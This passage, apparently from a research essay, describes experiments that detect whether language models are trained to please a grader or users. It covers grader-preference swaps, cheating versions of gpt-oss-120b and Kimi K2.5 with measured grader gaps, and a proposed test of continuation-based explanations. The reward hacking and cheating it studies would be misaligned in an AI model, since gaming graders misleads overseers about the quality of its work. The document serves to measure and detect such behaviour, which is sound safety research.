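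The version with two opposing authorities worked much better, identifying the right authority for all three models on short Python problems. For the model trained to please the grader, for instance, swapping the grader's and the user's preferences changed the model's rate of using a particular Python construction by 81 percentage points.

The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers think the training didn't fully work, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this model had learned its aim least well. That is plausible, since the model favoured users more than the original did. But this kind of validation is limited, because when a test disagrees with the aim researchers tried to instil, the test could be wrong or the training could have failed.

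They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the study, reports that the average grader gap for one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b. In a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched the other researchers' view that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

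There seems to be no published test of this kind for explanations based on sampled continuations, but we could run one with the two models from the start of this section. We could train one model to give correct answers and the other to give long ones, using problems on which careful answers are both correct and long. The two models' continuations should look much the same on those problems, so if we inferred the aim directly from the continuations, we would have to attribute the same aim to both models. We could then give each model a way to be long without being correct, such as padding a quick answer, and check whether the explanation had predicted which model would use it.

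Passing such a test wouldn't guarantee that the method works on ordinary models. Højmark and colleagues' three models learned their aims by imitating edited transcripts, which state the aim outright. If reinforcement learning gives a model an aim, that aim may be weaker, apply only to some tasks or exist alongside old textbook habits. Any of these would make it harder to find.
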